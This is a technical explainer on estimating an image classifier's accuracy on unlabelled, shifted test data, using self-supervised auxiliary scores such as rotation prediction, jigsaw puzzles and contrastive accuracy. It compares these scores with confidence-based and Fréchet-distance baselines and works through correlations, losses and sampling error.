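# Self-supervised auxiliary tasks as a proxy for classifier accuracy on shifted data

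## Estimating accuracy when the test set has no labels

Unsupervised accuracy estimation means estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. One method is to train the classifier on two tasks at once. The main task might be naming the object in a photograph. The auxiliary task is one whose answers come from the data itself, such as predicting how far a photograph has been rotated. The network's accuracy on the auxiliary task (its auxiliary score) can therefore be measured on any collection of images, and across many collections it often rises and falls with accuracy on the main task. Most published tests of this method used image classifiers from 2021 to 2024.

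Tumour detection shows why someone would want such an estimate. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with realistic changes between training and test data, includes small images, or patches, of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The classifier has to tell whether a patch contains tumour. It learns from 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals, according to the counts in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Standard networks averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the same three hospitals, but 70.3% on patches from a hospital absent from training. Half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would score about 50%. Koh and colleagues picked that hospital because its slides looked the most different, so this is a harder case than is typical.

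They could compute the 70.3% only because pathologists had also annotated the new hospital's slides. A hospital that installs the classifier without annotating its own slides would continue to assume the 93% applied. This is the usual situation in medicine, where labels are often late or too expensive to obtain, according to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). A hospital also can't infer accuracy on its own data from a model's general reputation, since *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that chest X-ray models differ widely in how well they perform across institutions.

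Stated formally, there is a labelled training set from a distribution P over pairs of inputs and labels, a fixed classifier f that learned from it, and a test set of m inputs x₁, …, xₘ from another distribution Q. Each test input has a true label yⱼ, but nobody has written it down. The number to estimate is

acc(f) = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An estimator sees the classifier, the training data and the unlabelled inputs, and returns one number. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) defines success as a small absolute difference between that number and acc(f). The same paper treats finding the individual mistakes as a separate and harder problem.

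No method that uses only the inputs can estimate accuracy correctly under every possible shift, so every estimator depends on an assumption about what has changed. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common assumption is that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its label stays the same.

### Why held-out accuracy misleads

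The usual practice is to set some labelled data aside before training, test the classifier on it and report the accuracy. This works if future data come from the same source. The held-out set is drawn from P, so its accuracy approaches the accuracy under P as the set grows. In the tumour case, the held-out set had 33,560 patches. If those were independent (patches from the same slide are not quite), the held-out accuracy of 93.2% would have a standard error of about 0.14 points. It was still 22.9 points away from the accuracy at the new hospital. Ten times as many held-out patches would have reduced the standard error without closing that gap.

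In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) measured the error that comes from assuming a classifier's accuracy will stay the same on new data. They tested a dozen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared their accuracy on ImageNet's own held-out images with their accuracy on other test sets. The average gap was 23 percentage points on test sets collected in other ways, 33 points on artificially corrupted images, and 87 points on photographs chosen to make ImageNet classifiers fail. Subtracting a fixed margin from the original accuracy therefore doesn't help much either, because the right margin depends on the test set, and measuring it would require labels.

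Koh and colleagues caution that part of such a gap may exist because the new data are harder in themselves. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, for instance, and crowded wheat heads are difficult to pick out even for a detector trained on the same fields. In that case, no method of training would close the whole gap. This matters to someone trying to repair a classifier, but someone who only wants to know its accuracy can ignore it, since the estimate has to be low whether the images are unfamiliar or just hard.

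### Three kinds of shift

A shifted test set comes from a different distribution than the training data. In synthetic shift, a program creates the test set by altering existing images. The standard example is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and weather effects, to the test images of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Each corruption is applied at five severities, which gives 75 test sets. Blurring a photograph of a truck doesn't change its class, so the original labels still apply and researchers can compute the true accuracy without labeling the images again.

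Natural shift comes from differences in how people gathered the data, as with the new hospital, and small differences can be enough. Guillory and colleagues cite studies in which researchers rebuilt a benchmark's test set, tried hard to follow the original procedure, and still saw accuracy change substantially. They also warn that a method that copes with synthetic shift may be useless on natural shift. This matters because researchers can produce hundreds of synthetic test sets, but natural ones with the right classes and full labels are scarce.

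In subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same but the subgroups within them change. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that learns "dog" from poodles and terriers and is then tested on Dalmatians. Santurkar and colleagues built such tests by grouping ImageNet's classes into broader ones, then randomly splitting the original classes in each group between training and testing. Most networks lost more than 30% in accuracy. Human annotators lost only a little, but their task was easier because they sorted images between two groups at a time. Koh and colleagues use the same term for a milder change, in which every subgroup appears in training and only the proportions differ.

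All of these keep the same list of classes. If a photograph shows something outside that list, every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

### A task that can always be graded

In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the inputs themselves. For example, a network can learn to predict whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Whoever rotated it already knows the angle, so no annotator is needed. Researchers invented this task and others, such as reassembling a jigsaw of the image or restoring its colours, to teach networks useful features from unlabelled data.

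Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, use rotation prediction to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled test sets. Rotating an image produces its rotation label, so we can measure a network's rotation accuracy on any set of images, including those from a new hospital. If rotation accuracy and classification accuracy move together from one test set to the next, we may be able to estimate the second from the first. In their conference talk, Deng and colleagues gave the examples of a face-recognition model installed in an airport and a 3D object detector taken to a new city, where every move would otherwise require annotating new data.

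Accuracy on the auxiliary task is a useful proxy only if it rises and falls with classifier accuracy. The definitions of the two tasks don't guarantee this, since a network could in principle lose one skill and keep the other, so the relationship has to be checked on labelled test sets.

### Correlation and error

Published results include correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together across a group of test sets, and errors, which measure how far estimates are from the true values. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The five test sets below are invented. Their estimates come from a calibration line, a straight line fitted beforehand to other test sets with known labels. In this example, the line is "auxiliary score plus 2".

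| Test set | Auxiliary score (%) | True accuracy (%) | Estimate (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 82 | 92 | +10 |
| B | 80 | 66 | 82 | +16 |
| C | 70 | 68 | 72 | +4 |
| D | 60 | 47 | 62 | +15 |
| E | 50 | 37 | 52 | +15 |

The Pearson correlation r measures how close the pairs of score and accuracy lie to some straight line. Write sᵢ and aᵢ for the score and accuracy on test set i, with a bar for the mean. Then

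r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²),

which runs from −1 to 1 and comes to 0.96 here. R² is the share of the variance in accuracy that the best straight line explains. With a single predictor it equals r², so 0.93. The Spearman correlation ρ applies the formula for r to ranks instead of values, and therefore asks only whether the order agrees. Sets B and C are the wrong way round, which brings ρ down to 0.90.

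Every estimate is too high, although all three numbers look excellent. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors ignoring their signs, is 12 points. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is 12.8 points. RMSE gives large errors more weight.

The reason is that correlation does not depend on the level or scale of the estimates. Adding 20 points to every estimate, or halving them all, would leave r at 0.96. A line fitted to these five test sets would reduce the MAE to 3.3 points, but fitting it requires the missing labels. A high r therefore shows that some line would estimate accuracy well, but not that the available line does. A hospital with a single unlabelled test set needs the available line to be accurate, and it cannot compute a correlation from one test set.

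### Confidence, feature distance and rotation

Accuracy can be estimated without labels from the classifier's confidence, which is the largest probability it assigns to any class. If answers at 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level, the average confidence over an unlabelled set would equal the accuracy. Under shift, average confidence is usually too high, so Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences, which estimates the drop in accuracy as the average confidence on familiar data minus the average confidence on the new set. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2023) summarises another method, average thresholded confidence. This method finds the confidence cut-off that reproduces the known accuracy on labelled data, then takes the share of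 new images above it as the accuracy estimate.

Such confidence-based estimators need no second task and no special training, so they are the baseline an auxiliary score has to beat. Researchers are still improving them. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the confidences separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident and class imbalance often makes this worse.

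Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, a paper presented at the vision conference CVPR in 2021, took a different route and gave the problem the name automatic model evaluation. They treated a whole dataset as one data point. Starting from a labelled seed set, they replaced the backgrounds and applied random image transformations to make 3,000 versions of a set of handwritten digits and 1,600 versions of a set of photographs. Each version kept its labels, so they knew the classifier's accuracy on every one. They then measured how far each version had moved from the training data, using the activations in the classifier's next-to-last layer as features. The measure was the Fréchet distance,

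FD = ‖μ₀ − μ‖² + Tr(Σ₀ + Σ − 2(Σ₀Σ)^½),

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the features on the training set, and μ and Σ those on the version at hand. The first term grows as the centre of the features moves, the second as their spread changes. Accuracy fell as distance grew, with ρ at about −0.91, and a straight line through the points turned a distance into an accuracy estimate.

The line was less accurate on real test sets than that ρ might suggest. For Caltech, a set of object photographs, it predicted 79.77% accuracy when the true figure was 93.40%. Deng and Zheng attribute the error to Caltech's pictures, which show one prominent object on a plain background. This makes them easy to classify but also puts them far from the cluttered everyday scenes the classifier was trained on, and the distance doesn't measure whether a shift makes images easier or harder. A small neural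 network that received the feature means and covariances as well as the distance came closer, predicting 89.39%. Guillory and colleagues later found the Fréchet distance unreliable on natural shifts of ImageNet, where plain average confidence worked better.

The rotation paper followed at ICML in 2021. *SelfAugment* (2020) had already used rotation accuracy as a label-free measure, but to compare the features that different training recipes produce. Deng and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied the test set. Rotation accuracy has an advantage over a distance because it measures performance, and images that are easy to classify should also be easy to orient, even if their backgrounds are unusual. On Caltech, the regression line based on rotation accuracy predicted 90.70% accuracy for a newly trained network, whose true accuracy was 92.61%. *CAME* (2023) later replaced rotation with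 a contrastive task, in which the model picks out an image's altered copy from a batch.

Deng and colleagues report a correlation of r > 0.88 between auxiliary-task accuracy and classifier accuracy across their synthetic test sets in every setup, including handwritten digits. When they used the line fitted to the synthetic digit sets to estimate accuracy on USPS, a real set of digits from another source, the estimate was 53.10%, while the true accuracy was 65.52%.

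## Rotation and jigsaw tasks: training and scoring

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) proposed rotation prediction as a training task in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*. They argued that a network can hardly predict rotations without learning to recognise kinds of objects. To detect that a photograph of a dog is upside down, for example, it has to find the dog, tell its head from its legs and learn which way up dogs usually appear.

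Deng and colleagues used rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, as Gidaris and colleagues had. A program can make these turns by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, which leaves no trace in the picture. A turn of 45 degrees requires computing new pixel values and cropping away empty corners, and a network might learn to detect those side effects instead of recognizing the object. Gidaris and colleagues trained networks on several sets of angles, then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the features from each. Accuracy was 89.06% with the four angles, 88.51% with eight, 87.46% with only 0 and 180 degrees, and 85.52% with only 90 and 270 degrees. These numbers measure how useful the features are for classification, so they don't show which angles would give the best accuracy estimates.

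### One network with two heads

The network is an ordinary image classifier with one extra layer, the rotation head. Most of the network is a shared backbone, such as a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The class head, a single fully connected layer, turns the features into K probabilities, one per class. The rotation head, also a single fully connected layer, turns the same features into four probabilities, one per angle. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so the rotation head has 8,196 parameters, compared with more than 20 million in the backbone.

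Joint training needs a labelled image x with class y. The network sees the image upright and predicts its class. It also sees the image at all four angles and predicts the angle each time. The losses are

L_cls = CE(y, c(b(x))),

L_rot = ¼ Σᵣ CE(r, h(b(Rᵣx))), with r = 0°, 90°, 180°, 270°,

L = L_cls + L_rot,

where b is the backbone, c the class head, h the rotation head, and Rᵣ turns an image by r degrees. CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer.

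Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct class, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 to the correct angles of the four copies. The class loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The four rotation losses are 0.11, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.36, which average 0.42, so the total is 0.64. Training changes the weights to reduce this total across the training set.

The class loss trains the class head, the rotation loss trains the rotation head, and both train the backbone. The class head is given only upright images, so it is never trained to recognise a truck lying on its side. The two losses have equal weight, so there is no weighting to tune. Training uses all four copies of each image together, as Gidaris and colleagues did. They found in early experiments that this worked significantly better than picking one angle at random each time.

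### Computing the score and its sampling error

After training, the weights stay fixed. For a test set of m unlabelled images, a program makes the four copies of each image, and the rotation head gives its most probable angle for every copy. The auxiliary score is the share of right answers,

s = (1/4m) Σⱼ Σᵣ 1[h(b(Rᵣxⱼ)) = r].

If the network gets all four copies of one image right and two copies of another, the score on those two images is 6/8, or 75%. Random guessing gives 25%. Scoring takes four passes through the network per image, but the classifier needs the pass on the upright copy anyway.

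A different sample of photographs from the same source would give a slightly different score. A score of 90% on 1,000 images comes from 4,000 answers, four per image. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 4,000), or 0.47 percentage points. They probably aren't, because a blurred or cluttered photograph is hard to orient from any angle. In the extreme case where the four answers about an image are always all right or all wrong, the 4,000 answers contain no more information than 1,000 would, and the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points.

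The real value should lie between these two. If c is the correlation between two answers about the same image, then

SE = √(s(1 − s)(1 + 3c) / 4m),

which gives 0.65 points for c = 0.3. In practice there is no need to estimate c. One can take the share of right answers for each image (0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1), compute the standard deviation of these shares across images, and divide by √m.

The range would be 1.5 to 3 points with 100 images and 0.15 to 0.3 points with 10,000. A calibration line multiplies this sampling error by its slope. Even so, with a thousand or more test images, sampling error is small compared with a miss like the 12 points on USPS. Errors that large come from the relationship between the two tasks, so collecting more unlabelled images does little to reduce them.

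### What rotation costs the classifier

Deng and colleagues require that an auxiliary task not make the main task harder to learn, that it need as little change to the network as possible, and that it not reduce classification accuracy. These requirements are meant to keep the task from harming the classifier whose accuracy it helps estimate.

The rotation task needs only one extra layer. Three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 had almost the same accuracy with and without it. Adding the task took accuracy from 94.65% to 94.75% for DenseNet-40, from 92.86% to 92.84% for ResNet-26 and from 92.31% to 92.51% for VGG-19. The reported spread around each figure is 0.10 to 0.20 points, so none of these differences means much. Whether the main task became harder to learn was not measured separately, so the unchanged accuracy is also the only evidence that it didn't.

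These accuracies come from CIFAR-10's own test images, but the estimates are for shifted images. *Improving Self-Supervised Learning for Out-of-Distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier* (Boonlia, Dam and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison under shift. With the rotation task, accuracy rose from 83.30% to 85.05% on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes. Among networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, it rose from 60.85% to 64.82% on USPS but fell from 22.25% to 19.74% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The paper reports one figure for each case and no spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If the differences are real, a jointly trained classifier can match the original on unshifted images and still differ from it by several points on a shifted test set, so an accuracy estimate for one would not apply to the other.

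They aimed to raise accuracy under shift rather than estimate it, so they added a second class head, making three heads in total. Training alternates between the joint training described above and a step that keeps the original class head fixed and minimises the class loss minus the extra head's loss. They intend the subtracted loss to counteract the class head's influence on the backbone. According to the abstract, only the extra head changes in this step, but the update equation also changes the backbone. The equation must be correct if the method has any effect, because changing the extra head alone could not affect the other two heads.

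The third head brought accuracy to 86.90% on CIFAR-10.1 and 65.22% on USPS. On SVHN, accuracy reached 21.09%, still below that of the plain classifier. Boonlia and colleagues attribute the gains to better rotation prediction, but they report no rotation accuracies to test this explanation. They also don't check whether the rotation score still follows classification accuracy once the extra head has changed the backbone, which would be necessary before using their network to estimate accuracy.

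### Jigsaw puzzles and colourisation

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (Noroozi and Favaro, 2016) uses a version of the jigsaw task in which a program cuts a square from an image, divides it into a three-by-three grid and shuffles the nine tiles. The network has to predict which order the program used. Nine tiles have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, far too many for a classification task, so the program picks from a fixed list of, say, 1,000 orders and the network predicts the chosen order's position on the list. With a list of that length, random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

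The list of tile orders largely determines how hard the puzzle is. Noroozi and Favaro measured 97% accuracy with 10 orders, 88% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. Accuracy fell to 54% when they chose 1,000 similar orders, because two orders may differ only by a swap of two tiles that may look alike. A jigsaw score therefore means little without knowing which list was used. Rotation scores don't have this problem because the task always uses the same four angles.

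A network can also solve the puzzle without recognising anything, by matching lines and colours across the edges of neighbouring tiles. To prevent this, Noroozi and Favaro left random gaps between the tiles. Removing the gaps raised puzzle accuracy from 88% to 98% but lowered the features' object detection score from 52.6 to 47.7. A network that solves puzzles by matching edges could therefore have a high jigsaw score on images it can't classify, which would make the score a misleading estimate of classifier accuracy.

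The nine-tile jigsaw network passes each tile separately through the same layers and combines the nine results only near the top, which is a much bigger change than one extra layer. *SelfAugment* used a simpler version that shuffles the four quarters of an image, which gives 4! = 24 orders and a chance accuracy of about 4%.

When Deng and colleagues replaced rotation with jigsaw puzzles on CIFAR-10, the auxiliary score still followed classification accuracy across shifted test sets. The correlation r was 0.953 for ResNet-26 and 0.958 for ResNet-44, compared with 0.975 and 0.981 for rotation. But the classifiers were less accurate on the ordinary test set, at 90.90% instead of 92.84% for ResNet-26 and 91.81% instead of 93.73% for ResNet-44. Jigsaw fails the third requirement because of this drop, which amounts to roughly 30% more mistakes.

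The paper gives neither the grid size nor the number of tile orders, so it is hard to say whether an easier puzzle would reduce classifier accuracy less. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a three-by-three puzzle would have tiles about 10 pixels across, which may be too small to show much of an object.

In colourisation, the network predicts an image's colours from a grey version. Deng and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this task made classification training unstable, which they attributed to the missing colour information. They do not report a correlation for it. Colourisation also did worst of the three auxiliary tasks that *SelfAugment* used to rank 61 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different recipes. The rank correlation with classification accuracy was 0.966 for rotation, 0.919 for jigsaw and 0.612 for colourisation. Because *SelfAugment* compared networks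 rather than test sets, its results support the choice of rotation only indirectly.

### Correlations within one network

Deng and colleagues measured the correlation across hundreds of synthetic test sets for each network. For digits, they made 1,000 sets by pasting photographs behind the MNIST test images. For CIFAR-10, they used the 75 corrupted sets of CIFAR-10-C and added 425 more, each made with three randomly chosen transformations such as sharpening, brightening or changing the colour temperature. They used the same approach for CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and 12 kinds of object from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

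| Images | Classes | Synthetic sets | Correlation r | Variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1,000 | above 0.88 | above 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 500 | 0.977 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 0.910 to 0.950 | 0.83 to 0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 0.919 to 0.921 | 0.84 to 0.85 |
| COCO | 12 | 500 | 0.883 | 0.78 |

The CIFAR-10 figure is for DenseNet-40 (another table in the paper lists 0.981), and the figures for four other networks are between 0.975 and 0.990. The CIFAR-100 range covers three networks, and the Tiny ImageNet range covers two.

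Deng and colleagues suspect that the correlation weakens as the number of classes grows, since rotation always has four possible answers while classification may have hundreds. CIFAR-100 supports this explanation, since its images resemble those of CIFAR-10 but its correlations are lower. However, COCO has the lowest correlation in the table despite having only 12 classes. Its photographs are more cluttered, which might matter more than the number of classes. The value of r also depends on how widely accuracy varies among the test sets. If accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to very low, r is higher than if all the sets are about equally hard, even when the points lie equally close to the line.

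One of the seven transformations used to create the CIFAR-10 test sets rotates the image by a random amount. If the three transformations for each set were chosen uniformly, about 180 of the 425 sets contain tilted images. Tilting interferes with the auxiliary task, since an image at 45 degrees is halfway between two of the possible answers. Tilted images are also harder to classify, so these sets might strengthen or weaken the correlation. Separate correlations with and without them would show which, but the paper reports only the combined figure.

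*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) included the rotation score as a baseline and reported a weaker result for CIFAR-10. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Across 18 types of corruption at five severities, the rotation score explained 82% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three networks, and 87% on CIFAR-100. Average confidence explained 90% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100. The rotation score's CIFAR-100 figure agrees with the table above, but its CIFAR-10 figure is well below 95%. The cause of the CIFAR-10 gap is unclear because both the networks and the test sets differ from those of Deng and colleagues, but a correlation near 0.98 on CIFAR-10 may not hold with another training recipe.

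### Adding a head to a finished classifier

A hospital that buys a finished classifier can't train it jointly with rotation. It could freeze the network's weights and train only a new rotation head on top of the features, which requires images but no class labels. The classifier's predictions, and therefore its accuracy, would stay the same. But training on class labels alone may have removed information about orientation from the features, since a dog has the same label at any angle.

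An experiment by Noroozi and Favaro suggests that a classifier's features retain much of the information about how the parts of an image fit together, though the higher layers retain less than the lower ones. They took AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to classify ImageNet, locked some of its layers, and retrained the layers above them to solve jigsaws. With only the first layer locked, the network solved 88% of the puzzles, which matched their best result from training on puzzles from the start. With four convolutional layers locked it solved 83%, and with all five it solved 74%. A single-layer head would probably have extracted less from the same features, because it can do less than the layers they retrained.

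*SelfAugment* has evidence against using a bigger head to make up for weak features. The researchers added rotation heads to frozen networks that had been trained on unlabelled images by a contrastive method. With a head of two layers instead of one, rotation accuracy improved, but its rank correlation with classification accuracy fell from 0.966 to 0.904. Their explanation is that a larger head can learn rotation features of its own, so the score depends less on the quality of the backbone. The result again comes from comparing networks, but the explanation should also hold for shifted test sets, and it favours a single layer.

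A 2023 competition came closer to the hospital's situation. According to Ecosyste.ms' *DataCV Challenge @ CVPR 2023* (2023), an indexed copy of the organisers' instructions, entrants had to estimate the accuracy of two public CIFAR-10 classifiers on unlabelled test sets. The organisers supplied a rotation baseline. The instructions omit how they trained its head, but the classifiers were fixed in advance, so the backbone was probably frozen. Over 40 validation sets, the rotation estimates had an RMSE of 7.1 points for one classifier (ResNet-56) and 13.4 for the other (RepVGG-A0), while estimates from average confidence had RMSEs of 7.0 and 8.7. On CIFAR-10.1 alone, the rotation estimates were off by 7.3 and 16.7 points, compared with 3.7 for the jointly trained DenseNet-40 of Deng and colleagues. Joint training may not fully explain the difference, because the networks and calibration sets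 also differed. A fair test would train one copy of a classifier jointly with the rotation head, add the head to another copy after training, and score both on the same shifted sets.

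## Contrastive tasks: training and scoring

In a contrastive task, the network has to recognise which pictures come from the same original. A program makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, for example by cropping a random part and changing the colours. The network turns each copy into a list of features. Training makes the features of two copies of the same image (a positive pair) similar to each other and dissimilar to those of copies of all other images (the negatives).

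Contrastive training uses no class labels, but images of the same class tend to end up with similar features. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, explain this with two cars. A crop from each may show little more than a tyre, so the two crops get similar features. Training also makes each crop's features similar to those of other crops from the same car, so the two cars end up with similar features.

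### The InfoNCE loss

The usual loss for this task is InfoNCE. A batch of N images gives 2N copies. The network turns copy i into a feature vector zᵢ of length 1, so the dot product zᵢ·zₖ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Write zᵢ⁺ for the features of copy i's partner. The loss for copy i is

ℓᵢ = −ln [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ],

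where k runs over the other 2N − 1 copies, including the partner. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how much differences in similarity matter. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right partner, so this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with 2N − 1 possible answers. The contrastive loss L_NCE is the average of ℓᵢ over all copies.

As an example, a batch has two images, a truck and a dog, and the network gives each copy only two features, so each copy is a point on a circle. The truck's copies are at 0° and 40°, the dog's are at 70° and 120°, and τ is 0.5. The first truck copy has a similarity of cos 40° = 0.77 with its partner, and of 0.34 and −0.50 with the dog copies. Dividing by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 4.63, 1.98 and 0.37, which add up to 6.98. The probability of the partner is 4.63/6.98 = 0.663, and the loss is −ln 0.663 = 0.41.

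| Copy | Similarity to partner | Highest similarity to the other image | Probability of partner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, 0° | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.663 | 0.41 |
| Truck, 40° | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.396 | 0.93 |
| Dog, 70° | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.321 | 1.13 |
| Dog, 120° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.670 | 0.40 |

The average loss is 0.72. The copies at 40° and 70° have the largest losses because they are closer to each other than to their partners, so the network would mismatch both. A lower temperature widens the gap between small and large losses. At τ = 0.07, the loss of the first truck copy drops from 0.41 to 0.002, while that of the second rises from 0.93 to 1.64.

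Some versions leave the partner out of the sum in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues do so, citing earlier studies in which this improved the features and removed the need for very large batches. The omission changes the training but not how a finished network is scored, because it doesn't affect which copy is most similar.

### Joint training and contrastive accuracy

*CAME*, presented at the vision conference ICCV in 2023, trains a classifier jointly with a contrastive task. It follows SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. The shared backbone feeds a class head and a second head, called a projection head, which produces the vectors z. Each training step uses one batch of labelled images for the class loss and another batch, without its labels, for the contrastive loss. Both come from the same training set. The total loss is

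L = L_CE + λ L_NCE,

where L_CE is the class loss and λ sets the weight of the contrastive task. The main CIFAR-10 result uses λ = 0.001. With batches of 128 images, a network that guesses has a contrastive loss of about ln 255 = 5.5 and a class loss of ln 10 = 2.3. The contrastive task therefore adds only about 0.006 to the total at the start, though its share grows as the class loss falls. The class labels probably shape most of the backbone, which makes this closer to adding a head to a finished classifier than equal-weight training with rotation is.

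To score a test set, a program makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image and sorts the images into batches of N. The network compares one copy of each image with the N second copies in its batch and picks the most similar. Contrastive accuracy is the share of right picks,

s = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ zᵢ·z′ⱼ = i],

averaged over the batches, where zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the features of the two copies of image i. In the example above, the first truck copy finds its partner (0.77 against −0.50) but the first dog copy does not (0.64 against 0.87), so s is 50%.

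The formulas in *CAME* count how often the network picks the right partner, but the text describes a soft version that uses the probability the network gives to the right partner. The two scores would differ, so anyone who reproduces the method has to choose one and use it throughout.

### Why batch size and alterations must stay fixed

A larger batch makes the task harder because each added image brings another wrong copy that could look more similar than the right one. Suppose each wrong copy does so with a probability of 0.001, independently of the others. Contrastive accuracy for a batch of N images is then 0.999^(N−1), which is 88% for 128 images, 77% for 256 and 13% for 2,048. The real decline is probably gentler, since a few difficult images are likely to account for many of the mismatches. Even so, calibrating with batches of 128 and scoring the test set with batches of 256 could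 lower the score by several points even if the data hasn't changed.

Batch size may also explain part of the gap between the contrastive accuracies reported in *CAME*. The CIFAR-10 network scores 88.47% on CIFAR-10.1, but the digit network scores only 42.98% on USPS and 14.19% on SVHN. Training used batches of 128 for CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for digits. If scoring used the same sizes, the digit network had to choose from 16 times as many copies.

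A task can also be too easy. On CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, average contrastive accuracy was 98.74%, while classifier accuracy was only 48.04%. Because the contrastive scores are bunched near 100%, the calibration line has to be steep, so small sampling errors in those scores become large errors in the estimated classifier accuracy. A larger batch would probably have spread the scores out more.

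The score also depends on how the images are batched. With a batch size of 128, a test set of 200 images leaves a second batch of 72, which is easier because each image competes with fewer others. If the files are sorted by class, each image competes mostly with others of its own class, which is harder than a random mix. Near-duplicate images also make the task harder. Shuffling the images fixes the sorting problem, and dropping or refilling the last batch fixes the difference in batch size, but near-duplicates remain a problem.

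The choice of alterations affects the score just as much. SimCLR's default crop keeps between 8% and 100% of an image's area, so the smallest crop of a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image is about 9 by 9 pixels. If every crop kept at least 90% of the area, the copies would be nearly identical and the score would be close to 100% on most test sets, whereas tiny crops would bring it close to chance. The alterations are random, so scores vary slightly between runs on the same images, and averaging several runs reduces this noise.

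The alterations even determine whether the task is related to the classes. Zhang and colleagues construct positive pairs for which a network can meet the goals of contrastive learning perfectly while a classifier built on its features does no better than guessing. They find that strong alterations are needed to connect images of the same class, but alterations that are too strong also mix up different classes.

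Rotation and contrastive tasks can also conflict. Contrastive training teaches a network to ignore the alterations made to images, whereas rotation prediction requires features that preserve the angle. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) therefore warns that rotation prediction is a suitable label-free measure only if the pretraining alterations did not include rotations.

### How stable the CIFAR-10 correlation is

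The headline correlation between contrastive accuracy and classifier accuracy on CIFAR-10 is r = 0.957, measured across 400 synthetic test sets. It belongs to a single network, a DenseNet-40 with random seed 0. *CAME* reports what happened when one setting changed at a time:

| Change | r | Estimation error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (DenseNet-40, seed 0, λ = 0.001) | 0.957 | 0.49 |
| Seed 21 | 0.892 | 0.65 |
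| Seed 42 | 0.869 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.853 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.854 | 0.63 |
| VGG-11 | 0.816 | 1.17 |
| VGG-19 | 0.863 | 0.77 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.91 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.946 | 2.87 |
| λ = 1 | 0.953 | 0.71 |
| MoCo-v1 | 0.868 | 1.20 |
| MoCo-v2 | 0.893 | 0.88 |
| BYOL | 0.922 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.900 | 1.00 |

Changing only the random seed moved r from 0.957 to 0.869, so the share of variance explained fell from 92% to 76%. The paper still concludes that the method is robust to the seed. The average r over the three seeds is 0.906, and the headline figure comes from the best seed.

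This spread makes the rest of the table hard to interpret, because each of the other settings seems to have had only one run. The correlations for BYOL, MoCo-v2 and pretraining are within the range of the three seeds, and the one for MoCo-v1 is just below it, so these runs can't show that SimCLR is better than the alternatives. It's also unclear what changed in the MoCo and BYOL rows. According to the text, the whole framework did, but the table's caption mentions only the image alterations, and BYOL normally trains without negatives.

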